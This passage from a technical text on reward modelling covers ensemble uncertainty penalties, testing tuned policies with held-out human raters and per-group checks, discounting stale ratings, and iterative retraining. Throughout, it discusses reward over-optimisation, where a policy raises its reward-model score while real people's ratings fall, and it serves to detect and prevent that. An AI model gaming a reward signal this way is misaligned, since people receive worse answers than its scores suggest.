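If a developer subtracts the predicted variance across people to protect the policy from reward-model errors, response A is penalized permanently, even though the model describes it perfectly. Response D gets no penalty, even though one of the ten models predicts that it will harm everyone. The penalty also shrinks when the model misses objectors, which is when the developer most needs it. If the model predicts that 2.5% of people will object to response A, instead of 10%, the predicted variance falls from 1.44 to 0.39 and the score before the penalty rises.

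The opposite mistake is to rely on an ensemble to protect minorities. While ratings are scarce, the models' estimates of how many people response A misleads may differ, and the penalty discourages that response. Once there is enough data for the estimates to settle on 10%, the penalty disappears and the minority loses its protection. Before then, the penalty can even harm a small group. If few low-income students have rated the admissions chatbot, the models' estimates will probably differ most on the value of mentioning the Pell Grant, so the policy will avoid mentioning it.

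*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two spreads separately but lowers the reward for both. It treats people's annotations as noisy samples of a single reward, so when the population is divided, it in effect trains the model to avoid controversy.

Developers who do want to penalise disagreement should check the scale of their variances, because comparisons alone don't determine it, as Fang and colleagues showed. Suppose two responses have means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Subtracting each variance from its mean gives 0 and 0.25, so the second response scores higher. If we halve all four numbers, the predicted win rates don't change, but the results become 0.25 and 0.19, so the first response scores higher. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this reversal.

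Ensembles trained on comparisons have a similar problem with the zero point. One model might score two responses at 1 and 0.5, and another might score them at 5 and 4.5. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so the models make the same prediction about the comparison, but the standard deviation of each response's scores across the two models is 2.8. *RewardUQ* warns that developers often overlook this.

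Even a well-calibrated ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. In the example with 16 equal responses, averaging four models with independent errors would reduce the expected top score from 0.73 to 0.46. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the score would fall only to 0.62. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training was not significantly better than using the latest one. Averaging, or taking the lowest score, worked better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

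An ensemble can also be used without a penalty. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its answers over the possibilities that different reward functions favour. With noisy judges of mathematics problems, this method was more robust than penalising the ensemble's spread or taking its minimum. However, mathematics problems have right answers, so the experiment tests the method on ignorance of the right answer rather than on differences in what people prefer.

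### A test procedure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough. For a policy trained on the expected reward, the raters should come from the target population and should not have supplied any of the training data. They rate how the tuned policy, the reference policy and a baseline respond to new prompts, without knowing which system wrote each response. Neither simulated raters nor the reward model used in training can replace these human raters.

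| Measurement | Failure it reveals | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from new people, against the reward model's prediction | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint or strengthen the KL penalty, then collect ratings of the policy's responses |
| Average rating in each group | Some groups pay for others' gains | Find out whether the reward model predicted the loss, then correct the model or reconsider the weights |
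| Score of the worst-off group | A group does worse than under the reference policy | Delay release, confirm with new raters, and set a minimum for that group |
| Share of ratings in the lowest category | Serious harm hidden by a good average | Read the responses, collect more ratings of similar ones, and limit this share or use a low quantile |
| Variety of answers to the same prompt | Legitimate views have disappeared | Apply a remedy for narrowing, or personalise |
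| Difference from a policy trained on pooled labels from the same judgements | Averaging over people did not cause the improvement | Use the simpler method, or look for the real cause |

The first measurement is most useful when repeated at several points in training. If the predicted average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.8 while people's ratings go from 0.5 to 0.55 to 0.45, the middle checkpoint is the best. Choosing a checkpoint this way is also a form of optimisation. The highest of several noisy ratings tends to be an overestimate, so the final estimate should come from a different set of raters.

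Results for each group can show whether a loss comes from the reward model or from the objective. In this invented example, the majority is 90% of the population.

| | Pooled-label baseline | Tuned policy, predicted | Tuned policy, new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minority | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| **Population average** | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The tuned policy beats the baseline on average, but the minority's rating has fallen by 0.80. The reward model predicted a fall of only 0.05, so the developer needs better data about the minority. If the model had predicted a fall of 0.30, more data wouldn't help, because the training objective allows the minority to lose when the majority gains more. A developer who wanted to prevent that loss would have to change the weights or the objective.

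This comparison requires a reward model that makes separate predictions for each group. A model such as DPRM, which predicts only the whole population's ratings, allows a rougher check of its predicted distribution against the real one. If it predicts that 2% of ratings will be a −3 and the real figure is 8%, it has missed objections, even if other errors make the mean correct. Wolf and colleagues similarly compared whole distributions of scores from their trained and gold models. The differences increased again at high KL divergences, including some that the averages didn't show.

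The worst group's score tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If eight groups have the same true average and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.14 too low on average. A second sample from that group shows how much of the deficit is real. Developers should choose the groups before they see the results, because if they try enough ways of dividing people, some group will appear to have done badly.

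To judge the variety of the tuned policy's answers, the developer should sample several for each prompt, have people identify the views they express, and compare those views with the ones in the reference policy's answers and the ones the population holds. For both this test and the comparison with the baseline, the developer should report results on disputed prompts separately.

### Ratings that never expire

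A policy can pass all these tests and still become outdated. Li and colleagues include changing preferences among the problems that DPRM should solve. They add new ratings to a response's stored distribution with the same running average they used for the personas' verdicts. This average, which they call a *Bayesian updater*, gives every rating equal weight, regardless of its age.

If 80 of 100 ratings are in the top category, that category's share is 80%. Suppose opinion then turns completely, and every new rating falls elsewhere. The share reaches 50% only after 60 new ratings:

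$$\frac{80}{100+60} = 0.5$$

With 800 out of 1,000, it would take 600. The more past ratings the developer has, the longer the average takes to reflect a change in opinion. If the other 20 of the original 100 ratings were 0.5 and the 60 new ones are all −1, the stored mean is still positive, at 0.19.

The updater also counts people twice when they change their minds, because its formula adds each new rating as if it came from a new person. Li and colleagues say that it handles shifted preferences, but if ten people give a response a 1 and later all change to −1, the response's stored mean is 0 rather than −1. Replacing each person's old rating would fix this, but the developer would have to record who gave it.

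An update changes only the stored distribution for the response that people rated. The reward model and the policy stay the same until the developer retrains each of them. The experiments with DPRM used the updater only before training began, so they do not show how well the updater follows opinion over time.

### Discounting and scheduled re-rating

One remedy is to give older ratings less weight. With a half-life of six months, a rating from a year ago counts as a quarter of a new one. The 100 old ratings then have a total weight of 25, of which 20 is in the top category, and 15 new ratings elsewhere are enough to bring its share to 50%:

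$$\frac{20}{25+15} = 0.5$$

Discounting makes the average noisier, because it relies on fewer ratings. It also makes manipulation easier, since an organised group can now get the same effect from 15 false ratings that it previously got from 60. A suitable half-life depends on the subject, because opinions about a politician can change in a week, while preferences about recipe format probably last for years.

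Discounting can also underweight groups that rate responses less often. Suppose a minority supplied 10% of the ratings, all of them a year ago, and the majority's ratings are all new. The minority's weight falls from 10% to 2.7%, although its share of the population hasn't changed. The developer can prevent this by discounting within each group and then weighting the groups by their population shares. If a group has no recent ratings, the developer needs to collect some.

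In scheduled re-rating, a new sample from the population rates a fixed set of responses every few months. The set is chosen to include some responses that people disagreed about and some that they agreed on. Because the responses stay the same, changes in the policy's writing don't affect the results.

When the population's average ratings change, asking some of the original raters to take part again helps to explain why. If their ratings have changed too, opinions have changed. If their ratings are stable, the population itself is probably different, perhaps because the chatbot has attracted new customers, and the developer may be able to reweight the existing ratings by group instead of replacing them. Either way, the reward model and the policy need retraining if the new averages would change which responses score highest.

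### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

People have to judge the current policy's responses to check whether the reward model scores them accurately. Re-rating a fixed set of old responses can't show this. The developer adds the new judgements to the training data, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy again.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this process, collecting the gold model's preferences on responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Pooling the data from every round worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of constant size. All three approaches prevented the collapse at high KL divergence that followed a single round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

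Restarting from the reference policy in every round produced the most reliable policies. Policies that continued from the previous round's result over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, partly because their answers had become less varied. Starting from a point between the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst cases. A developer should therefore keep the reference policy and retrain from it, even though this discards the computation spent on the last version.

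When people's preferences change, their old ratings may no longer be valid, so the advice to pool all the data does not fully apply. The gold model's old labels stayed valid because it applied the same preferences in every round. A developer can still keep the old responses, which help the reward model recognise a wider range of text, but should discount the old ratings or ask people to rate a sample of the responses again.

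Lang and colleagues tried to retrain the reward model without human input. In one version, the policy writes ten answers to each instruction, and a program groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, an answer from it becomes the preferred response in a synthetic comparison, and an answer from another group becomes the rejected one. Human judges preferred the retrained policy's answers to those of a fixed reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 test instructions, this 2.3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

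This shortcut has a more basic fault when the population disagrees. It treats the policy's most common answer as the one people prefer, so a policy that already favours the majority would learn to favour it more. It also can't detect a change in opinion, because the new comparisons add no information about what people think now.
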